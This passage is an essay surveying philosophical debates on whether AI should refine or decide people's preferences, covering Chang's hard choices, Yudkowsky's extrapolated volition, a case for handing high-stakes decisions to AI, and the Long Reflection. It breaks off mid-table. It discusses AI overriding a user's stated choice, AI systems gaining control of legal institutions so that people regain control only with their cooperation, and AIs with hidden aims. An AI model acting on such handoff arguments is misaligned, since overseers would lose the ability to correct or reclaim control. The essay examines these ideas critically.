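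Aspiration is also hard to reconcile with Bau's second step, because Leo cannot specify what he is looking for. He can only listen, notice what holds his attention, and revise his idea of what he wants as he goes.

### Choosing to become someone else

Some experiences change a person too much for her to judge them beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, calls these transformative, and says that people cannot imagine and evaluate them as they normally would. The usual way to assess a choice is to multiply the value $u_i$ of each possible outcome by its probability $p_i$ and add up the results:

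$$\sum_i p_i u_i$$

Paul thinks a woman deciding whether to have her first child does not know what value being a parent would have for her.

The experience may also change what she wants. She might rank her career above a family now and below it once she is a mother. If she decides by her present preferences, she ignores those of the person who will live with the result, but if she decides by the later ones, she lets someone who doesn't yet exist overrule her. An AI system could supply some of the missing information by predicting how satisfied she would be, but she couldn't use that prediction to settle which set of preferences to go by.

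Callard answers that people don't usually face such a choice all at once. As Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, another review of the book, people who become parents have typically spent a long time imagining parenthood, learning about it and watching other people's children. By the time they decide to go ahead, they have already begun to acquire a parent's values. The woman therefore chooses partly by her old preferences and partly by new ones.

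This view is convincing for changes that people can make gradually. It works less well for an operation that gives hearing to someone deaf from birth, because the patient cannot learn what sound is like by practicing beforehand. Gradual change is also risky, since each step slightly changes the person who judges the next one, as when someone is drawn into a cult. It helps if the person can pause along the way, ask what her earlier self would have thought, and still turn back.

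### When neither option is better

Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, gives a different reason why people cannot delegate every choice. She argues that sometimes neither of two options is better, and yet they aren't equally good. Suppose a diner tastes a slice of apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and thinks that neither tastes better. If they were exactly as good as each other, a small improvement to the pie would settle the matter. Writing $\succ$ for "tastes better than" and $\sim$ for "tastes exactly as good as":

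$$\text{pie} \sim \text{sorbet} \;\text{ and }\; \text{pie with cream} \succ \text{pie} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{pie with cream} \succ \text{sorbet}$$

But the diner may well think that cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet. In that case the plain pie and the sorbet were not equal. Chang says they are *on a par*, meaning that they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. She thinks many choices between careers, partners and places to live are like this, and calls them hard choices.

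Chang doesn't think the difficulty comes from ignorance, since the diner is the authority on how things taste to her. Nor does she think it comes from the lack of a common unit of measurement. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but anyone can see that the achievement contributes more to a good life. Chang also argues that the options can be compared, because people seem to choose between them rationally, which would otherwise be impossible.

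A sceptic could reply that the diner's judgement is just imprecise. She can easily tell that cream improves the pie, but she may miss an equally large difference between pie and sorbet because they are harder to compare. The kidney study doesn't settle the matter, since participants would waver between evenly matched patients if such options were on a par, but also if people were bad at comparing them.

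Parity also exposes people to a version of the money pump. The diner could trade her pie and cream for the sorbet, then trade the sorbet for a plain pie. Neither trade would give her something worse than what she had just before it, but she would end up with a worse dessert than the one she started with.

Chang thinks that in hard choices, a person can *commit* to an option and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Someone choosing between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security that law offers. That security already favoured law, but her commitment makes it count for more, and law may now be the better choice for her. Another person could just as reasonably commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. People can also *drift*, taking the easiest path or the one that pleases their parents, without committing to anything. Chang says that many law students are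 drifters, but she allows that drifting is rational.

A commitment adds reasons only where the existing ones leave the options on a par, so nobody can create a good reason to murder someone by willing it. If factory farming is seriously wrong, Ana cannot make chicken the better dinner by committing to its taste. It is also unclear how well a commitment protects against the swaps of pie and sorbet. It would give the diner a reason to keep the sorbet, but Chang says a person can undo a commitment a moment later.

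### Where Chang's AI design puts the human

Chang would let machines make some decisions. In *Human in the Loop!*, she notes that algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they qualify for a mortgage, and she expects such systems to spread. She objects that they treat every choice as having either a best answer or an exact tie. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports her proposal for a fourth possible output, in which the system recognises a hard choice and defers to a human. A coin toss would be acceptable for an exact tie, but she thinks that options being on a par never justifies one.

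Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) illustrates the design with a hiring system. The system finds two leading candidates: Arun, who is highly productive, and Bing, who is less productive but a more creative problem-solver and a better colleague. It marks the choice as hard and passes it to the hiring committee. If the committee commits the firm to productivity, the system gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee drifts towards Arun, the system records the choice but does not change the weights.

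In her view, even a perfect prediction of what the committee would commit to could not replace its decision, because the extra value exists only if the committee has actually made the commitment. A system that changed its weights based on a prediction would begin to treat some later hard choices as easy, and the committee would never see them. Her view directly challenges the hope that machines can work out what people would want and act on it.

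The challenge is only as strong as the claim that commitment creates reasons. Someone who rejects that claim could say that when neither option is better, a machine that picks one has made no mistake. Chang answers a similar point in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice might be reasonable, but the child would grow into the person the parents wanted. The comparison has force even for people who doubt her theory of reasons, because it depends only on the idea that people should have a large part in shaping their own lives.

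The design also has practical problems. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built to balance several objectives cannot identify hard choices, and that putting a human in the loop is inadequate in many settings where agents work. Chang accepts that her approach would be too slow for some uses and thinks AI is less suitable for those uses, though companies competing on speed may disagree.

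### Authority without skill

Having a stake in a decision doesn't make someone good at making it, and neither does having the authority to make it. A four-year-old with a bag of candy is the one who would get sick from eating it, but his parents are still right to take it away. Most people would defend an adult's right to eat the whole bag while thinking him foolish. His mistake harms mainly himself, but a foolish request to a very capable machine could harm many other people.

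Bau proposes education, and he wants people to design AI that improves their ability to choose. He gives no evidence that schools can teach people to refine their preferences as they teach reading. Some critics go further and argue that refining preferences is a kind of computation, so machines will eventually be better at that too.

The case for doing one's own refining is strongest where the options are on a par or the person is still learning what to value, and weakest where they would plainly regret the choice by their own standards. The child with the candy would wish, an hour later, that someone had stopped him, so he loses very little by getting help from someone who knows more. The child whose parents choose his career may have no better option for them to find. He needs to commit to a life or learn to value one, and with such help he could lose a good part of what makes his life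 his own.

In practice, an AI system that handles most of Ana's affairs would often have to tell these situations apart. If it mistook a hard choice for an easy one, it would settle the matter without asking her, and she might never learn that she had a choice to make.

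## The view that machines should work out what we would want

Since people can refine their own preferences badly, some writers think machines should do it for them. Their case rests on a short argument:

1. To improve a person's preferences is to find out what she would want after better thinking.
2. Finding that out is a cognitive task.
3. Machines will surpass people at cognitive tasks.
4. So machines will be better than people at improving people's preferences.

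### Testing the premises

Most of the evidence that machines will surpass people comes from tasks with checkable answers. Nobody could check a machine's prediction of what a person would want after a century of careful thought, and the machine would have no examples to learn from, because nobody has ever thought carefully for that long. It could test predictions over shorter periods, such as which dinners the person will regret.

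A reader's comment on *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay in favour of AI-assisted moral thinking, raises a related worry. Any step of reasoning may be wrong, so the more steps a thinker takes before checking the result against experience, the likelier a serious mistake becomes. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the chance that a chain of 100 steps contains no mistake is

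$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A machine could reduce the risk by reaching the same conclusion in several independent ways. The essay argues that careful thought usually leads to better decisions than haste. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how far to trust a conclusion that experience has never tested.

The safer premise is that finding out what someone would want is a cognitive task. To predict what Ana would want, a machine would have to model her feelings as well as her beliefs, but that is cognitive work too. The premise fails only if there is no fact about what she would want.

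That possibility is the main threat to the claim that improving a preference means finding something. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a robot whose programmers have written its goal into a slot in its code. Anyone could make the robot cleverer and better informed without changing that goal. People instead have a tangle of beliefs, wants and habits, which any procedure for idealising them has to turn into a goal. If Chang and Callard are right, people do part of this through commitment and aspiration, so the goal doesn't exist until they have done it.

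The premise still holds for many ordinary mistakes, such as Lonnie's craving for milk. He would want clear fluids whatever sort of person he became, and a machine that knew more medicine than he did could work that out for him.

Finding a better preference is also different from improving the one a person has. Suppose Ana wants chicken, but an assistant works out that a wiser Ana would want lentils, and orders them. It has acted on a better preference than hers, but she still wants chicken. At most, the argument supports the claim that machines will be better at discovering what people would want, where there is something to discover. Under the two main proposals, machines would act on what they find, whether or not anyone's actual preferences change.

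### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

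*Extrapolation* means working out someone's idealised preferences on their behalf. Yudkowsky proposes that a very capable AI system do this for everyone alive, starting from a model of each person's mind. It would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, and were more the person they wished to be. It would also model how people would influence one another as they matured together, since nobody forms their values alone. For Ana, knowing more would include knowing how farms keep chickens, and being more the person she wishes to be would mean losing her craving for meat.

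In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the system doesn't count the killing as part of his volition. The system should also take into account people's wishes about the extrapolation itself, and leave out any desire that its owner would want left out.

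The system also estimates how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky defines *distance* as how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. *Spread* is how unpredictable her wishes are, and *muddle* is how far they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. The greater the distance, spread or muddle, the less the system should do, and it should need much better evidence to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose it found an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

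Finally, the system looks for wishes that agree. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents this as a way to avoid programming any particular moral theory into a machine. Yudkowsky wants to avoid this because he thinks programmers have no special right to choose a theory and would probably choose badly.

### When people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky expects some conflicts to disappear during extrapolation. People who disagree about a fact would stop disagreeing once they knew it. He also thinks the wishes of people who love everyone add up, while hatreds tend to cancel out because each side in a feud wants the other to lose.

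When people's wishes still conflict, the system weighs how strongly and how clearly people want something as well as how many want it. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if the system multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would have to care more than six times as much to win. It should also be easier to block an agreement than to create one. If people's wishes diverge too much, the system leaves the options open, and if they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it shuts down safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the required sense.

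Within two days of writing these rules, he changed his mind about their role and decided the system should mainly ask what people would want in its place, which might be another AI system, a constitution or nothing. He thought a strong enough agreement should be able to replace the original rules entirely, because a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove by compromise.

This leaves minorities exposed. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to exclude the other 20%. A questioner objected that some rights should hold whatever the majority wants. Yudkowsky replied that the system could learn about such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten of them, he would get at least three wrong. He also rejected giving each person a separate extrapolation from the start. A collective system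 could later choose to become an individual one, but he thought individuals acting separately could never rewrite the rules governing how they dealt with each other.

His main safeguard is a possible *Last Judge*, a person who sees the predicted outcome before the system takes effect and can only answer yes or no. The judge could prevent a disaster but could not change the outcome to suit herself. This protects a minority less than a bill of rights would, because it depends on one person's reaction on one occasion.

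### The case for handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and pursue whatever is objectively right. If nothing is objectively right, they should act as if a parliament had decided, with seats shared among moral theories according to how many people would accept each after ideal reflection. The pseudonymous author is a utilitarian who wrote the essay while visiting the research group Forethought.

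He expects AI systems to do this better than people because they could be more virtuous, more competent and faster. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim for honesty and compassion, and he thinks there is no obvious limit to how far they can go. AI systems could also answer questions that are too hard for people, such as how to share out the resources of space without a ruinous race for them. Speed matters because a crisis may unfold faster than any person can think.

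He wants these systems to go beyond present human values because he thinks every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and that ours is unlikely to be the first exception. Even subtle errors could be costly. One theory of population ethics measures how good a population is by adding up everyone's wellbeing $w_i$. Another counts only how far each person's wellbeing is above or below a critical level $c$:

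$$\sum_i w_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i (w_i - c)$$

If a billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and the critical level is 2, the population is worth plus one billion on the first theory and minus one billion on the second. He guesses that a world run on a compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world with no such guidance would have less than a tenth of that. Together, these guesses imply that the unguided world would have less than 1% of the value of the best, but he has no measurements to support either guess.

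He doesn't think better advice would be enough. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it, he says, and Ana is an example. But people who ignore a machine's advice about what to eat seem unlikely to let it govern them. He replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more capable successor despite some disagreements.

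### Conditions and objections

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that handoff should wait until AI systems meet six conditions. People need strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, either from seeing them behave well when they could get away with behaving badly or from researchers reading their motives directly. The systems must be good at philosophy, and sometimes hold moral views that people don't. They must be willing to revise their values rather than lock them in. Their preferences must still be coherent enough to change only for good reasons. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. And they must have done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company, before people begin a period of making major decisions in consultation with them.

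Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. A company's accounts show whether it made money, but it is harder to tell whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best people. He suggests asking professional philosophers, but they disagree about ethics, so their approval would show that a system argues well without showing that it is right. In METR's tests, models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

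An obvious objection to handoff is that it would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog compares handoff to electing representatives, and adds that few people object to denying children the vote. He also suggests a deal in which people keep the solar system and AI systems direct the use of almost everything beyond it. His main reply is that people might neglect the interests of digital minds (conscious programs) on an enormous scale, and he expects such minds to make up nearly all future beings. He concludes that handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for each person who lost a say, based on an estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans.

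This reply depends on programs being able to have experiences, and on AI systems treating them better than people would. The comparison with elections is weak because voters can remove a representative. He proposes that an early handoff include a legal process for people to take back control, but he also thinks that handing off means eventually giving AI systems control of the legal system. People could then use that process only if the AI systems cooperated.

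Another objection is that the AI systems might adopt values that people find alien. He answers that today's values won't survive unless someone fixes them in place forever, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. Otherwise values will drift, and without guidance the ones that spread best will prevail, whether or not they are good. He also argues that people have reason to follow their better-informed selves. For example, a man about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to stop, even if he doesn't know about the poison.

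The choice between fixing values and letting them drift leaves out much of how values have changed. People argued, had new experiences and raised children who disagreed with them. Their ancestors might have found the resulting values alien, but people took part in producing them. The poisoned glass, like Lonnie's milk, is an easy case because the information serves something the man already wants.

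Bentham's Bulldog also rejects letting people keep the final say while AI advises them. He compares it to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. But the beginner and Carlsen both want to win. A beginner who wanted a beautiful game more than a victory would have good reason to keep the veto.

### Which idealised self?

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on what people would want after ideal reflection, and so does the handoff proposal if there are no moral facts. This is a problem because what a person ends up wanting may depend on the order in which she learns things.

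Suppose Ana spends a year at a sanctuary for rescued hens and then a year on a small family farm. She might see the farm's birds as she had learned to see the ones at the sanctuary. If she went to the farm first, she might find the sanctuary sentimental. Either way, she would have had both experiences. If $v$ stands for her values now, and $f$ and $g$ for the effects of the farm and the sanctuary, the problem is that

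$$f(g(v)) \neq g(f(v))$$

Ten such experiences can come in 3,628,800 different orders. Some of these orders may lead to the same values, but nothing guarantees that they all will.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises much the same problem that Paul found in parenthood: a choice such as that between a religious and a secular life would change what the chooser loves and hates. A fully informed adviser would also have changed a great deal. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, reports Rosati's view that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A year before Rosati's paper, Sobel doubted that any single adviser could properly appreciate all the lives a person might lead. For example, an adviser who has sampled a thousand lives cannot experience a monastery the way someone who has known nothing else does.

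Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. An adviser would then have to take Ana's wish not to want meat as seriously as her craving. This answers the complaint about ideals, but the adviser still wouldn't know which new experiences should be allowed to change those ideals.

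Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it might regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it an insight. Being fully informed seems to require reading the book. If she decides now whether to read it, she may be mistaken about which influences to trust. Leaving the decision to her idealised self is circular, because someone first has to say how to idealise her. It is easy to find a procedure that the person it produces would endorse, since successful brainwashing would meet that condition.

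One reply is that the differences may not matter much. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, or at least give many of the same answers. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to torture cats, so he can treat torturing cats as a mistake without knowing which version to follow. Yudkowsky's idea of spread applies this to a machine, which could extrapolate Ana's values along many routes and act only where nearly all of them lead to the same answer. That would probably stop her from doing things she would bitterly regret, but it might not help her much in choosing a career or a faith. Carlsmith himself sees idealised selves as advisers, and thinks the person still has to decide which of them to listen to.

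### Taking a machine's word for it

A machine could also tell people its conclusions and leave them to act. Suppose Ben asks an assistant he trusts whether factory farming is wrong. It says yes, and he believes it without understanding the reasons. This is *moral deference*, adopting a moral judgement because someone else holds it. Most people happily defer to a weather forecast, but many feel that something is missing when they defer on a moral question.

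On the philosopher Alison Hills's account, Ben lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what follows in a similar case. Ben can repeat that factory farming is wrong, but if a friend offers him oysters, he has to ask the assistant again. Hills thinks people have good reason to seek such understanding themselves, even when they could get a true answer from someone else.

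David Enoch, who objects to idealising desires, defends deferring to better moral judges. When people are unsure what is right, they risk wronging others, and he thinks they should reduce that risk. Suppose Ben would judge correctly in 70 of 100 difficult cases and his assistant in 90. If Ben insisted on his own judgement, he would make 20 more mistakes, most of which would harm other people or animals. It would be self-indulgent to accept that harm for the sake of his own understanding.

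Hills and Enoch are partly concerned with different things. Enoch's argument is about what to do when a decision is due, while understanding takes time. If someone will be harmed tonight, Ben should follow the better judge and learn the reasons later. But he must first know that the assistant is the better judge. People can learn to trust a friend's moral judgement by repeatedly coming round to her view after thinking it over, so someone who never thought things over would have no such record.

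Yudkowsky firmly opposes deferring to his own system. He writes that it would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He doesn't want it to explain its reasoning, because he thinks people should work out their own philosophies. If they settled every question by consulting their extrapolated wishes, they might eventually have no other way to decide. He imagined the system giving humanity emergency help until people were wise enough to decide by voting directly.

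### If the machine's own values are wrong

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that handing power to an AI system with the wrong aims would be extremely bad. He thinks this is a reason to delay, not an objection in principle. He expects that people will be able to verify an advanced system's aims fairly soon after building it. He would hand over power gradually, as confidence grew, and might require leading AI systems from different companies to agree on a plan.

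Agreement between the systems would help most if they made different mistakes. If three systems each went wrong one time in ten, independently, they would all go wrong together only one time in a thousand. If they shared a source of error, perhaps because their developers used similar text and training methods, they could all go wrong together as often as one time in ten.

A system could also start with good values and reason its way to bad ones. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine the argument that people have no good reason to trust their values, because evolution shaped those values to help people reproduce, without regard to moral truth. They compare this to learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes the belief. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer be justified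 in holding it.

Philosophers dispute this argument, but Dale and Saad point out that it could change an AI system's values even if it is unsound. Bentham's Bulldog wants systems that revise their values in response to good arguments, but such systems might also mistake bad arguments for good ones. A system that never revised its values would avoid that danger but would keep any mistakes its makers had put into them. Dale and Saad favour giving several moral views a share in the decision, as in a parliament, to limit the damage from a mistake in any one of them.

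People would still have to judge whether a surprising conclusion was a discovery or an error. Yudkowsky recognized that this would be hard for a Last Judge. Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by much of American life in 2000, including marriages between black and white people, and a judge from 1800 might have blocked those changes. A judge today who was horrified by a machine's plan could not tell from her horror alone whether the mistake was hers or the machine's. If she approved the plan anyway because the machine reasoned better than she did, she would be deferring to the system she was supposed to check.

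## The view that people need more time first

A judge who cannot tell whether her horror at a machine's plan is a mistake might reasonably ask for more time to think. Several writers say that humanity should likewise put off irreversible decisions, such as building machines far more capable than humans, until people understand much better what they want. The delays they have in mind range from months to a million years, and they disagree about whether people need the time for thinking or for something else.

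### A century in a decade

Two researchers at Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that advanced AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. Their argument is about growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that developers could run at a given level of ability grows far faster, because running one gets about 10 times cheaper each year while the computing power available for it grows about 2.5 times:

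$$10 \times 2.5 = 25$$

This makes little difference while AI systems do only a small part of the world's research. But suppose they come to contribute as much as all human researchers combined. If each side's effort counts as one unit, the total would grow from 2 to about 26 in the following year.

Discoveries do not increase in proportion to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. The argument also assumes that the trends last until AI systems match human researchers, and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google are a reason to doubt that AI systems will do so soon.

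To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the last century at ten times its actual speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led them to take a different and much riskier course.

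If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time, but people would still think, talk and learn at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, for them, a tenfold speedup would be like living through ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced their Covid vaccine trial results, almost a month passed before a key meeting on emergency approval, possibly because the US regulator has to give 15 days' public notice. At ten times the pace, that month would contain ten months' worth of new technology.

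Moral opinion can change even more slowly. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery that appealed to the golden rule. Even their fellow Quakers in Philadelphia did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888. If technology had advanced ten times faster while moral opinion changed at the same pace, those 200 years would have contained 2,000 years' worth of inventions.

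The protesters had a good argument from the start, but much of the delay came about because many people profited from slavery and others took it for granted. Anyone who proposes to give humanity more time therefore has to say what would happen during that time.

### The Long Reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach *existential security*, a condition in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin is low and stays low. People could then take their time working out which future would be best, in a stage Ord calls the *Long Reflection*, before starting to create that future.

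Security comes first because even a small risk adds up over a long period. If the chance of ruin were one in a thousand each year, the chance of getting through 5,000 years of reflection would be

$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007$$

or less than 1%.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description by the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, which suggested a long reflection of perhaps tens of thousands of years. The economist Robin Hanson collects other estimates, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. Hanson opposes the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed the ban on all new technology that Hanson attacks. The delay would apply to radical steps, such as building superintelligence or sending people out across the galaxy, until humanity had made the risk low or found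 it unavoidable.

Ord calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it might achieve. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, so a thousand years would lose a millionth. But waiting could harm people alive now. Someone with an incurable disease that superintelligence might have cured gains nothing from a wise decision in the year 5000. Ord favors developing narrower and safer tools in the meantime, such as programs that prove theorems. These would help some people, though probably fewer than a superintelligence that worked as hoped.

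### The Long Self-Correction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, thinks "reflection" is the wrong word because it suggests that people only need more time to think. Dai argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that people are too flawed to build very powerful AI, to oversee it, or to serve as the model for its values.

He lists eight human flaws. People have no workable moral theory, since all the main ones have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it. In practice, much of morality is a contest for status, in which careful thought often counts against a person. Power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, motivate people far more than they admit when they discuss the future.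 Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily mislead them. Because they underestimate these flaws, they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obedient or ensuring that the right people build it first.

Several of these flaws would interfere with reflection itself. People who compete for status will go on competing while they reflect, and people who overrate their own reasoning may become more confident the longer they reason. Statistics offers a rough comparison. Suppose $n$ people each estimate the same quantity. Their estimates share a bias $b$, and each also has its own random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If they average their answers, the expected squared error is

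$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging more estimates shrinks the second term but not the first. Some of the wavering in the kidney study may be random error of this kind, which more time and more people could average out. Averaging would not remove a prejudice that everyone shares.

Dai is hopeful because people have made progress on these problems over a very long time, and they might continue if nobody gains the power to stop them permanently. He admits that he finds this progress mysterious and that the correction might fail.

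A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* finds nothing mysterious about moral progress. He thinks machines made slavery less useful to the rich, and television made it damaging for famous people to look cruel. He cites factory farming as evidence that the change is shallow, because people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. Ana, at least, would prefer to stop paying for it. But if he is right about the causes, moral progress could stop or reverse when the incentives change, however much time people have.

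Another commenter doubts that competition for status is simply a flaw, because status motivates most people to do anything at all. A third thinks the word "self" is misleading, because correction usually comes from other people with different blind spots. That fits the history of abolition, in which many slave owners changed only when others forced them to. Relying on a few AI systems for advice may be dangerous for the same reason. If millions of people consulted the same system, they would come to share its blind spots and be less able to correct one another.

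### What still divides Ord and Dai

In the discussion, Ord agreed with most of Dai's post. He sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing, with Dai's list showing what would have to change in people during the Long Reflection. Both men want the process to come before superintelligence. Ord hopes it would last thousands of years and wants it to include scientific work on what is physically achievable. He would keep it informal because a formal procedure might get stuck.

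Ord is more optimistic than Dai. For most of the past three thousand years, only a few scattered people had the freedom and education to think about how to live, and he is impressed by how far humanity came. He thinks that if people avoid the traps and keep going long enough, they should succeed. He is also unsure what it means to call humans "bad at philosophy", since there are no better philosophers to compare them with, though Dai could point to how often philosophers have been confident and wrong.

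Ord and Dai disagree most clearly about what should come first. Ord wants humanity to bring the urgent dangers under control before settling down to think. Dai replies that humanity's own flaws are one of those dangers. Even with every other danger under control, people might talk themselves into a terrible set of values, or grow overconfident and stop thinking too early. He thinks humanity will be secure only once it has mostly corrected these flaws.

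Each man's order of steps creates a problem. Ord asks people who have not yet reflected to make the wise global decisions that security requires, while Dai asks people to correct themselves over many generations without being safe from their own mistakes. Ord expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is more plausible if the delay holds back technologies that would make traps develop quickly, such as highly persuasive AI systems.

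### Separating deliberation from competition

A long delay requires rivals to stop competing, and they may refuse. Christiano has proposed a way for people to take their time without a truce. He worries that competition makes people hand decisions to whichever AI comes first and adopt whichever ideas spread best. Deliberation, by contrast, lets them become the people they want to be. Pausing competition completely would mean halting economic growth as well as war, because growth could give one side a lasting advantage.

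He would let competition continue but have AI systems compete on people's behalf. Suppose two rival countries each have AI systems that faithfully serve them. The systems earn money, defend the country and gather resources while the citizens think and argue at an ordinary human pace. Once the citizens know what they want, they tell the systems how to use those resources. Unlike a handoff, this leaves the final goals to people. It works only if the AI systems are loyal, and capable enough to keep the competition from affecting the citizens' discussion.

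Christiano describes several ways competition could return. People deliberate by talking to each other, but they can also use those conversations to manipulate each other. Delay can also prevent a compromise. While two countries don't know which will end up stronger, both have a reason to promise fair treatment. If they talk slowly while their machines advance quickly, one of them may become far stronger before they agree, and it will then have less reason to make that promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise think that people must agree to share power before superintelligence arrives.

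Dai's more basic worry, raised in reply to Christiano, is that competition may be what kept people's deliberation sound. He argues that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match Europe's wealth. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift like fashions in clothing, since people choose both partly to show which group they belong to. For example, a government with a false theory of farming eventually faces food shortages, but if AI systems kept food plentiful regardless, it might never have to give up the theory.

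Christiano sees little evidence that societies would slide backwards permanently without competition, though he grants that it is a useful check and that losing it is frightening. He guesses that bad deliberation would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Half of that loss would come from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and competition might prevent about half of those. On his figures, competition would preserve roughly 5% of the total value. Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's value. Neither estimate is based on data, and Dai says that direct evidence of permanent decline would be hard to find.

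The history of slavery counts somewhat against Dai here. Competition corrects false beliefs about crops and weapons much more reliably than it corrects bad values. European empires competed to trade in slaves, and the traders' profits were no evidence that the trade was right. So ending competition might remove an important check on people's factual beliefs without removing much of a check on their values. Christiano suggests keeping some safer forms of competition, such as between countries trying to be good places to live. That would at least give people somewhere better to go if their own country's ideas went wrong.

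### How much is more time worth?

Even people who want a delay disagree about whether to hold out for a long one. The issue came up in a discussion under MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay urging the effective altruism movement to prepare for advanced AI. Dai commented that some of the problems might take decades to solve, and that a shorter pause might not be enough. MacAskill replied that the value of extra time grows no faster than its logarithm. If a period of length $T$ has value $\log T$, then every doubling is worth the same:

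$$\log 12 - \log 6 = \log 20 - \log 10 = \log 2$$

Stretching the period of fastest AI progress from 6 months to 12 would therefore gain as much as stretching it from 10 years to 20, and would be far easier to arrange. MacAskill thinks the real curve flattens even faster, because research usually brings its largest gains early and the first few months would do most to keep people from being taken by surprise. He adds that the curve has to level off because time can't be worth more than a complete solution.

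It does have to level off eventually, but it might rise slowly for years before that. Half a bridge takes nobody across a river. Dai made the point with a formula in which the chance of solving a problem during a pause of $x$ years is

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1 + x/10}}$$

The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If a good future depends on solving four independent problems of this kind, the chance of solving them all is $f(x)^4$. For the first ten years, each added year raises that chance by more than the year before did.

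The result depends heavily on how quickly the problems are solved. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of success rises under Dai's formula and under a version in which the chance of failure halves every three months.

| Chance of failure halves every | Problems to solve | Gain from 6 months to 1 year | Gain from 10 years to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
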